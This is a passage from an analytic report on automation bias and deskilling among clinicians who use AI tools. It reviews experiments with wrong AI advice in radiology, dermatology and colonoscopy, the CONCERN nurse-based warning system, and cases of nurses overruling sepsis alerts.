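Other clinicians have been much more willing to follow wrong advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave eight chest X-rays each to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, along with advice that was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts produced all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

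On the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues infer that some doctors are consistently susceptible to wrong advice, but two cases are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case wrong, about a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right by chance, which is close to the actual result. The study also didn't test the doctors without advice, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes unaided.

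*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, reports a similar experiment with 27 radiologists. They graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer using what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

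These falls compare accuracy under wrong advice with accuracy under right advice, so they don't measure how much wrong advice harms a radiologist's own judgement. A radiologist who would grade 60% of cases correctly alone could reach 80% with right suggestions and drop to 20% with wrong ones. The fall would be 60 points, but only 40 of them would be harm. Still, if the inexperienced radiologists could do appreciably better than 20% alone, the wrong suggestions did them serious harm.

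In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians, mostly nurses, accepted 374 of 748 wrong AI recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). The 16% counts 26 unrecorded answers as rejections, and without them it is 13%. The participants had good reason to be suspicious, because 11 of the AI's 21 recommendations were wrong and they learned after every case whether the AI had been right. They also won or lost ten points on each case.

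Some of the accepted errors may not have been automation bias. The cases called for a diagnosis, which nurses do not usually make alone, and the researchers did not test whether the participants could have reached it without the AI. Someone who lacks the knowledge to reject a wrong diagnosis does not have the evidence against it that the definition of automation bias requires.

Doctors trained in AI also followed wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of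 the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. This trial also had no group working without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without the AI.

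Several differences might explain the contrast with the German dermatologists. The dermatologists were specialists working on cases in their own field, and they had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The doctors in Pakistan could read a recommendation before forming a view. A written diagnosis with reasons may also be harder to dismiss than a mark on a slider. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

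### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A clinician who misses an AI's error at the time may still discover it from the patient's outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from such outcomes. Across two experiments, 223 doctors recruited online each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient recovered. The labels were useless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

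In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients the AI labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20), but they gave it 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other. They also rated the reliability of the AI's labels at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

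In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both.

The doctors' own decisions made the AI's error harder to notice. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. A doctor who noticed only which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right, although the difference came from her own prescribing. She could have discovered the error by comparing only the treated patients in each group, since about 70% of them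 recovered in both. The physician who spread typhoid on his ward made a similar mistake, because he too caused the outcomes that seemed to prove him right.

This cannot explain the second experiment, where the same share of patients recovered in both groups whatever the doctors did. But a doctor who mainly remembered the patients who took the drug and recovered would have remembered about 16 in the group labelled highly sensitive and eight in the other.

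The gap between the two groups' ratings is stronger evidence than the ratings themselves. A doctor who misread "effectiveness" as the share of treated patients who recovered would have answered 70 in both experiments without being mistaken about the drug. But that misreading would not explain why the two groups' ratings differed.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them whether the AI was tested or experimental. Doctors also learn to follow protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, because the people who write them usually have far more data than any one doctor. But Vinas and colleagues point out that the doctors' estimates of effectiveness followed the labels, as well as their prescribing. A doctor can comply with a protocol and still notice that patients outside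 it recover just as often.

The boy's doctor would find it harder to learn from outcomes than the participants did, because she may never learn the result for a child she sends home. The participants learned every patient's result within seconds. If the doctor orders tests mainly for children the software gives a high rating, most of the mild infections she finds will be among them, and the software will seem better than it is.

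### No doubt, or doubt set aside

Clinicians who accept wrong advice may never have suspected the error, or they may have doubted the advice and followed it anyway. A warning or a second look might help those who had no doubts, but those who did need a reason to take their doubt seriously, or permission to act on it.

The best evidence that clinicians may never begin to doubt the AI comes from the eye-tracking study described earlier, in which radiologists looked at a mammogram less often and for less time when the AI wrongly marked nothing. If they had not looked at a suspicious shadow, it could hardly make them doubt the all-clear. AuntMinnie also reports that they spent 25 seconds on mammograms without marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Some of the extra time would have gone on checking the marks, but the difference fits the idea that marks draw radiologists' attention and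 that they pay less attention without them. The fever software's low rating is also an all-clear, and it gives the doctor nothing in particular to check.

There is weaker evidence that clinicians feel doubts and set them aside. Gaube and colleagues write that doctors often relied on wrong advice but felt less confident about it. The doctors may have sensed that something was wrong, or they may just have found those cases difficult, since people tend to be less confident about hard cases whatever an adviser tells them.

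In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although average trust was 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong recommendations than for right ones. As Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge, these results do not show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it. Half of the participants might have noticed a given error and rejected the recommendation, while the other half noticed nothing and accepted it. Average trust would then fall even though nobody had ignored a doubt. Choudhury and colleagues could learn more by comparing trust in the wrong recommendations that participants accepted with trust in the right ones they accepted. However, participants chose "accept" or "reject" before they rated their trust, so they may have adjusted the rating to fit the choice.

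Recording clinicians' answers before they see the AI's gives some evidence of whether they notice its errors. A dermatologist who wrote "malignant" and then read the AI's answer of "benign" must have known that they disagreed. But if she switched to the AI's answer, she may have concluded at once that the mistake was hers, without ever doubting the AI. In experiments that show the advice first, such as those on X-rays and mammograms, clinicians may never disagree with the AI at all.

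Researchers could separate the two failures by asking clinicians, before their final decision on each case, whether anything about the advice felt wrong. The Flemish doctors answered much the same question about sick children. Asking might create doubts, so the researchers would also need a comparison group that was not asked. None of the experiments on wrong advice described here did this.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a way to prompt doctors to question an AI's recommendations. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests. Each recommendation this group saw came with a rating and a traffic light, based on the average of three other language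 models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result suggests that some doctors accept wrong advice because nothing alerts them to it, though a red light could also have encouraged doctors who already had doubts to act on them. The warnings may work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors and the other three models had no particular reason to make them too. When a language model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may well make the same one and show a green light.

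### Which clinicians catch more errors

Clinicians usually accept wrong advice less often than right advice, so they are not simply obeying the AI. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the right ones. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) found a larger difference among ear specialists and trainees, who made 1,300 AI-assisted assessments of images. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases and then accepted its diagnosis in 395 of them. The diagnosis they accepted was correct in 379 of those 395 cases.

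The published counts imply that these clinicians switched to the correct answer in at least 84% of the cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own answer in about 70% of the cases where only they were right. They corrected 384 mistakes and turned 46 correct answers into wrong ones. They came far closer to appropriate reliance than the German dermatologists did.

Not all changes of mind are due to the AI. The clinicians changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones, and 33 of those correct answers had already matched the AI's. People who look at an image twice sometimes change their answer for no good reason, and researchers can mistake this for the influence of advice unless they include a group who look twice without advice.

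Experience often protects clinicians against wrong advice, as it partly did for the radiologists Dratsch and colleagues tested. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, on some brain scans that had none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans clearly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so each of these groups was tiny.

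*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both overall and among students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. One of the researchers thinks experienced doctors are better able to check the AI's explanations.

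Experience does not always help, though. When the ear specialists and trainees disagreed with the AI, professors rejected its advice 34% of the time, senior residents 16% and junior residents 20%. When they rejected it, the professors were right in 42% of cases, no better than the senior residents at 47%, while the junior residents were right in only 17%. Among the German dermatologists, those with more years in practice relied slightly less on the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

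In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Examiners disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of all cases, and corrected a mistake with the AI's help in 8%. An experienced clinician who resists bad advice may therefore be resisting the AI's advice in general.

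The evidence on confidence is more limited. Küper and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were sure of their own answer changed it less often after advice. Choudhury and colleagues found that trust fell further for wrong recommendations among people with higher self-confidence and among those with more than ten years' experience. They regard both results as ideas for further study. Their questionnaire also measured general belief in one's abilities, with items such as "I achieve the goals I set for myself", rather than confidence about a particular patient.

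Clinicians may also be more likely to overrule an AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a radiologist read each mammogram after a first reader, which was either another radiologist or an AI. The second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the setting the researchers had chosen.

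### Planted errors and rare ones

Most of these experiments included far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. The AI was wrong about 21% of the pictures shown to the German dermatologists, 25% of the X-rays in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, and about half of the cases in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. People who see that many errors have good reason to become suspicious, especially if they learn about each one immediately. One in 200 of the fever software's low ratings is wrong, so the boy's doctor might use it for months without seeing an error. She would have less practice at spotting errors and less reason to expect them.

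Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Errors that researchers choose at random will sometimes fall on cases that any clinician would recognise, whereas an AI's own mistakes often fall on cases that people also find difficult, as happened with the German melanomas. Errors that researchers design to be plausible could be harder to catch than the AI's own.

Some results on errors that an AI actually made are encouraging. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a 2025 study, tested a tool on X-rays of children with a brittle-bone disease. At least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the tool on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76, including 52 where the tool had missed a fracture. This shows that radiologists can see things an AI misses, but a majority of seven is a much better check than the single doctor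 who usually decides.

When errors are rare, most of a clinician's rejections can be mistaken, even if she stays just as alert. Suppose the boy's doctor rejects 50% of the software's wrong low ratings and 16.5% of its right ones, the same rates as in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. If five of 1,000 low ratings are wrong, she would reject two or three of those and 164 of the others, so only about 1.5% of her rejections would be justified. In the study, the figure was 77%, because much more of the advice was wrong.

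Her rejections could still be useful. The risk of serious infection would be 1.5% among the children whose ratings she rejected, which is above the 1% threshold used earlier for a blood test, and about 0.3% among those whose ratings she accepted. But she would have more than 60 false alarms for each infection she caught. A doctor with that experience could easily learn to ignore her doubts, even though they were worth acting on.

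Written cases and pictures leave out much of what might make a clinician doubt the AI. The boy's doctor can see how he holds himself, ask his mother what worries her, and examine him again in half an hour. If the doctor's doubts come from any of these, experiments with text underestimate her chance of catching the error. These experiments also leave out things that could make her miss it, such as a full waiting room or the end of a long shift. Participants in a web experiment also don't have to face the family if their decision is wrong.

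*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) studied conditions closer to practice, with the AI making suggestions while doctors talked to a simulated patient. The study still reports a signal of overreliance, so being able to question the patient does not by itself prevent it.

One trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors copied an AI's conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, and it did hardly better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. The result does suggest that the chatbot seldom changed what doctors wrote. But if its assessments were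 mostly right, doctors who copied them would have written much the same notes as doctors who worked the case out themselves. The comparison also could not detect a few copied errors among many ordinary notes, and the boy's doctor needs to catch errors that rare.

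## Keeping the skill that the check depends on

Most experiments on wrong AI advice last only an hour or two. These experiments show whether clinicians can catch an AI's errors now, but not whether they still could after five years of working with it. Clinicians developed the judgement they use to catch errors over years of deciding without AI. If AI takes over much of that work, they may lose some of their skill, a loss researchers call deskilling.

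### How using AI can weaken the judgement that checks it

The simplest cause of lost skill is lack of practice. Suppose the clinic lets the nurse send home any child who has a low rating and looks well. The boy's doctor would then see far fewer ordinary fevers, and her sense that a child is different depends on knowing what ordinary fevers look like.

Clinicians may also look less closely at the patients they do see. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors inspecting the bowel with a camera moved their eyes less when an AI helped them, and a study of mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

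The third cause is that the doctor gets feedback on her final decisions rather than on her own judgement. Suppose she is right about 80% of patients by herself, the AI is right about 90%, and she follows it whenever they disagree. Then 90% of her final decisions are correct, and this stays the same even if her own accuracy falls to 70%. Neither she nor the hospital will see any sign of the decline until she works without the AI.

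Meanwhile, she would have become a worse check on the AI. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she and it would now disagree about 340 patients in 1,000 instead of 260, and the AI would be wrong in only 21% of those disagreements instead of 31%.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI in Poland

Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy, the camera inspection of the large bowel, in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel's lining) on the endoscopist's screen. As part of a larger trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the AI was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used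 to it.

The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The detection rate fell by six percentage points overall (interval 1.6 to 10.5) and fell at all four centres.

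On the days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before the AI arrived. But comparing only the days with and without AI would make it seem that AI had raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group also use it on other days.

Workload could explain some of the drop. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Endoscopists who hurry tend to miss things, and hurrying would also explain why detection was lower on days with AI. The researchers couldn't check whether the endoscopists had hurried, because they had no data on how long each inspection took.

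The patients also differed between the two periods. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, but the later group was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma were about 30% lower with or without adjustment for sex and for being over or under 60. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing in more than a third of cases, so patients from the waiting list may have been at lower risk in ways that nobody could adjust for.

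Another possibility is regression to the mean. A centre that does unusually well for three months, partly by luck, will probably do worse in the next three. Consistent with this, the two centres with the highest initial rates (29.4% and 39.7%) had the largest falls (8.4 and 12.1 points). But regression to the mean less readily explains why rates fell at all four centres.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the idea that detection drifted over time, arguing that such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. The same argument counts against an actual loss of skill from using AI. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be just as bad for the patient, but probably easier to reverse.

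The missed growths may also have been mostly the less dangerous ones. The doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas (the growths most likely to become cancer) per patient before and 0.063 after, and they found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in the detection of advanced adenomas or cancers.

### After the AI is gone

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. At the start, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least five millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

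| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegians, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the starting odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish figure of 0.69 but includes a fall of about five percentage points. The trial is therefore evidence against a large lasting loss, but it provides less evidence about a modest one.

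The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone, which would fit lapsed attention better than lost skill. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under five millimetres. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss small polyps, the Polish team would have seen a drop and the Norwegian team might not have.

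Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues. Detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide some harm from the AI.

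There is very little evidence outside colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that using AI had made clinicians worse at working without it. That study can't tell us whether a GP's gut feeling about a sick child would fade in the same way as an endoscopist's ability to spot polyps, or faster, or not at all.

### Skills that trainees may never acquire

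An experienced doctor who loses a skill may recover it with practice, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire it. The trainee's lack of skill is harder to detect, because there are no earlier results to compare with hers, and her results with the AI may look excellent.

All the endoscopists in the Polish study were veterans, so it provides no evidence about trainees. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but the gain did not last. The table shows a rate of 36.3% after the AI was removed, against 31.9% before it was introduced, mostly because different doctors did the work. The three with the lowest rates at the start did 299 of the 678 procedures in the first phase and only 56 of the 476 in the last. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds were almost unchanged, at 1.03 times the original (interval 0.79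 to 1.34). They had expected the improvement to persist, but the AI seems to have helped these doctors without teaching them much.

It is harder to say whether the AI kept the junior doctors from learning. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they might have been expected to improve in that time, but Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies. A better test would assign some trainees to learn with AI and others without it, then compare how both groups perform without it. It would also start with beginners, because everyone in the Norwegian trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

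Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study it discusses, distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. In skill reallocation, a tool reliably does part of a task, so clinicians practise that part less and give their attention to something else. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing the folds where polyps hide. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or wrong.

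It matters a great deal which skill the boy's doctor stops practising. If the software interprets the five measurements and she uses the time saved to watch how he breathes and talk to his mother, she may become a better check on the software, because she'll have information that it lacks. If she uses the time to see the next patient, she loses practice at watching and talking to patients, which the software can't do for her.

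### How worried clinicians are

In a 2026 American survey, 74% of clinicians (77% of doctors and 70% of nurses) named deskilling as one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's report *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*.

The 74% figure covers several worries, because the survey defined deskilling as an overreliance on AI that reduces skills and the ability to spot errors, as Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports. It doesn't mean that 74% feel their own skills declining. In the same survey, 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting another source. Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells UpToDate, a reference work that clinicians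 use to check such answers.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) also found concern about losing skills. Of the 1,692 doctors surveyed, 88% were at least mildly concerned, and concern was stronger among those with less than ten years in practice. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November Doximity survey in which more than half of doctors used AI daily, and says that doctors worry about its possible effect on trainees. These surveys are poor evidence of how much skill clinicians are losing, because if AI is keeping a doctor's results up, that doctor would be among the last to notice the loss.

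### When the AI's input is a nurse's worry

Deskilling could do extra damage where the AI itself depends on clinicians' judgement. An American system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) predicts which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* explains that nurses who are worried about a patient might take the patient's pulse every hour instead of every four, or add a comment to the record. CONCERN looks for such patterns and updates a green, yellow or red risk score every hour for staff to see.

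The designers wanted to make this worry visible. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records have no equivalent. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which explains the thinking behind CONCERN, notes that colleagues rarely see the concerns nurses record in them.

Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues published a trial of the system in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They randomised whole hospital units rather than individual patients, so that either all the staff caring for a patient had the scores or none did. The trial covered 74 units in two health systems and, according to Liu's summary, 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, a difference of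 one death per 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives the reduction in the risk of death as 35.6%, a little less than the raw percentages imply, probably because the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, although reducing them was a goal in the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. The obvious explanation is that staff moved patients sooner when the score rose, which could also be why fewer died. The result is strong evidence that nurses' worry is worth acting on once their colleagues can see it. But because the trial compared the alert with usual care, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the worry and how much from having any hourly alert.

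Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. A nurse who comes to rely on it might see a green score, feel reassured and go back to measuring the pulse every four hours. The system would then have fewer signs of worry to detect, and the score would stay green while the patient got worse. A yellow score could also lead her to measure more often, and the extra measurements could push it to red. Neither effect seems to have cancelled the system's benefit during the trial. But the system's input came from nurses who had learned the job before it existed, and nurses who train with it may watch patients differently.

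The system is also a poor second opinion for the nurse whose worry it has detected. Suppose 1% of patients will deteriorate within a day, she is five times as likely to worry about those who will as about those who won't, and the score turns yellow exactly when she is worried. Her worry raises a patient's risk to about 5%. If she or a doctor counts the yellow score as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by five again, they will put the risk at about 20%, although the score has added nothing. In practice, the score also reflects other nurses' entries, so it may add something. A doctor who hasn't spoken to any of the nurses learns much more from it, because she didn't already know they were worried.

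### Practice, feedback and training

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun to introduce safeguards for doctors' skills and independent judgement. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", periods of routine or simulated work with the AI disabled. In another letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the AI's marks instead of polyps. Neither letter cites a trial in which such practice preserved skill.

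The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular unaided practice preserves skill. After AI was introduced, its endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than most hospitals would schedule, and detection fell in those procedures. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Perhaps the doctors treated AI-free days as an interruption and would have concentrated harder if they had known that someone was scoring them. The case for unaided work is stronger for trainees, who can hardly learn to judge patients alone without ever doing it, but that too needs testing. Simulation would provide unaided practice without withholding AI from real patients.

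The second remedy is to score the clinician's own answers. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. If a clinician records her answer before seeing the AI's, the hospital can do this for every patient while she keeps the AI's help. Comparing her first answers with what happened to the patients can show a decline that her final decisions would hide. None of the colonoscopy studies tried this, so the argument for it rests on what psychologists know about feedback and learning.

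For such an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist, a hospital would need about 800 unaided procedures before the fall and 800 after. The Polish team had an average of 76 per doctor in total and warned against reading much into individual results. Personal scores would be almost useless for the boy's doctor, who may see about one hidden serious infection a year. Her clinic could pool results from many doctors to learn whether their unease is still a reliable sign that a child is sick. It could also show her videos of feverish children whose outcomes it knows, ask for her gut feeling and tell her the answer at once. This would give her the quick feedback her job lacks, but someone would have to check that skill with videos carries over to seeing children in person.

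A third remedy is to train clinicians on cases where the AI fails. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose special teaching on serrated polyps, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Replying to the letters, the Polish researchers agree that finding these polyps takes more mental effort and that deskilling might therefore affect their detection more. General warnings about AI seem insufficient, because flawed recommendations still lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan after their 20-hour course. However, the study had no untrained group to show how much worse they might have done otherwise.

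More specific training might work better. The clinic could show its doctors the records of every infected child whom the fever software had rated low risk, including those who had taken paracetamol. The doctors would then know what to ask about when they see a low-risk rating. This training would prepare them only for failures already discovered, and the clinic would need new cases whenever the developer changed the model.

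## Whether clinicians are free to overrule the AI

Suppose the boy's doctor has kept her skill, examined him before opening the rating and noticed that something is wrong. She can protect him only if she is free to act on her doubt. She needs somewhere to keep him, time to examine him again, and an employer who won't hold it against her if his blood test is normal.

### A sepsis alert and a dialysis patient

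Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had good reason to disagree with an AI alert but was nearly prevented from overruling it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that an elderly woman had just arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

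Like Meehl's broken-leg case, Hart's objection rested on a fact he could see that changed the decision, and he could explain it in one sentence. But his objection succeeded only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. A nurse with only a bad feeling about the fluids would have had a much harder time.

The alert may have been correct. The article gives Hart's side, doesn't report whether the woman had sepsis, and notes that the hospital would not comment. But a patient can have sepsis and still be harmed by the usual treatment for it. The AI had only flagged sepsis, and the protocol turned the flag into an order for fluids. Hart therefore needed permission to depart from the protocol, because permission only to disagree with the software would not have helped him.

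### Protocol, rank and time

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, faced a similar rule. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, an alert flagged one of her patients as having sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. But the hospital required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol for every flagged patient, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it.

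Requiring approval can be defended because it gives the patient a second opinion, much as Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would. But Beebe needed approval only to overrule the alert. She could follow it without asking anyone, even though she thought it was wrong. On a busy night, a nurse who has to find a doctor before she can overrule an alert may well decide it is easier to follow it.

Rank can also make it hard for a nurse to pass on the AI's warning. *AI Can Help Patients* describes Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke that sent alerts to iPads monitored by nurses. The nurses were supposed to phone an emergency doctor immediately about every high-risk patient, but they ran into problems when they did. A nurse making this call has to tell a doctor that a machine has flagged the doctor's own patient as high-risk. If she privately doubts the alert, she also has to decide whether to say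 so.

Having to justify each overruling is hardest on clinicians who have only a gut feeling. If the fever software requires the boy's doctor to explain why she disagrees with its rating, she can't give the real reason, because she doesn't know it. She may choose "fast pulse" from a menu to get past the question. The clinic's records would then give his pulse as her reason, and nobody could use them to find out whether her unease had any predictive value. Including "gut feeling" in the menu would avoid this.

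Some hospitals leave the decision to clinicians but take up the time they need to make it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Staff had to evaluate every one, which took nurses away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. A false-alert rate of about half is good for an alarm about something uncommon, and far better than that of the Flemish doctors' gut feelings about apparently mild cases. But those doctors were already seeing the children, while Mitchell's colleagues had to leave one patient to check on another.

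The boy's doctor would soon run out of beds. Suppose she sees 30 children in an evening whom the software rates as low risk, and she is uneasy about one in six of them, roughly the rate in the earlier example. She would want to keep five for observation. If each needs a bed for three hours and the clinic has two beds free for six hours, it can keep only four. She would have to send one of the five home even though she is free to overrule the software.

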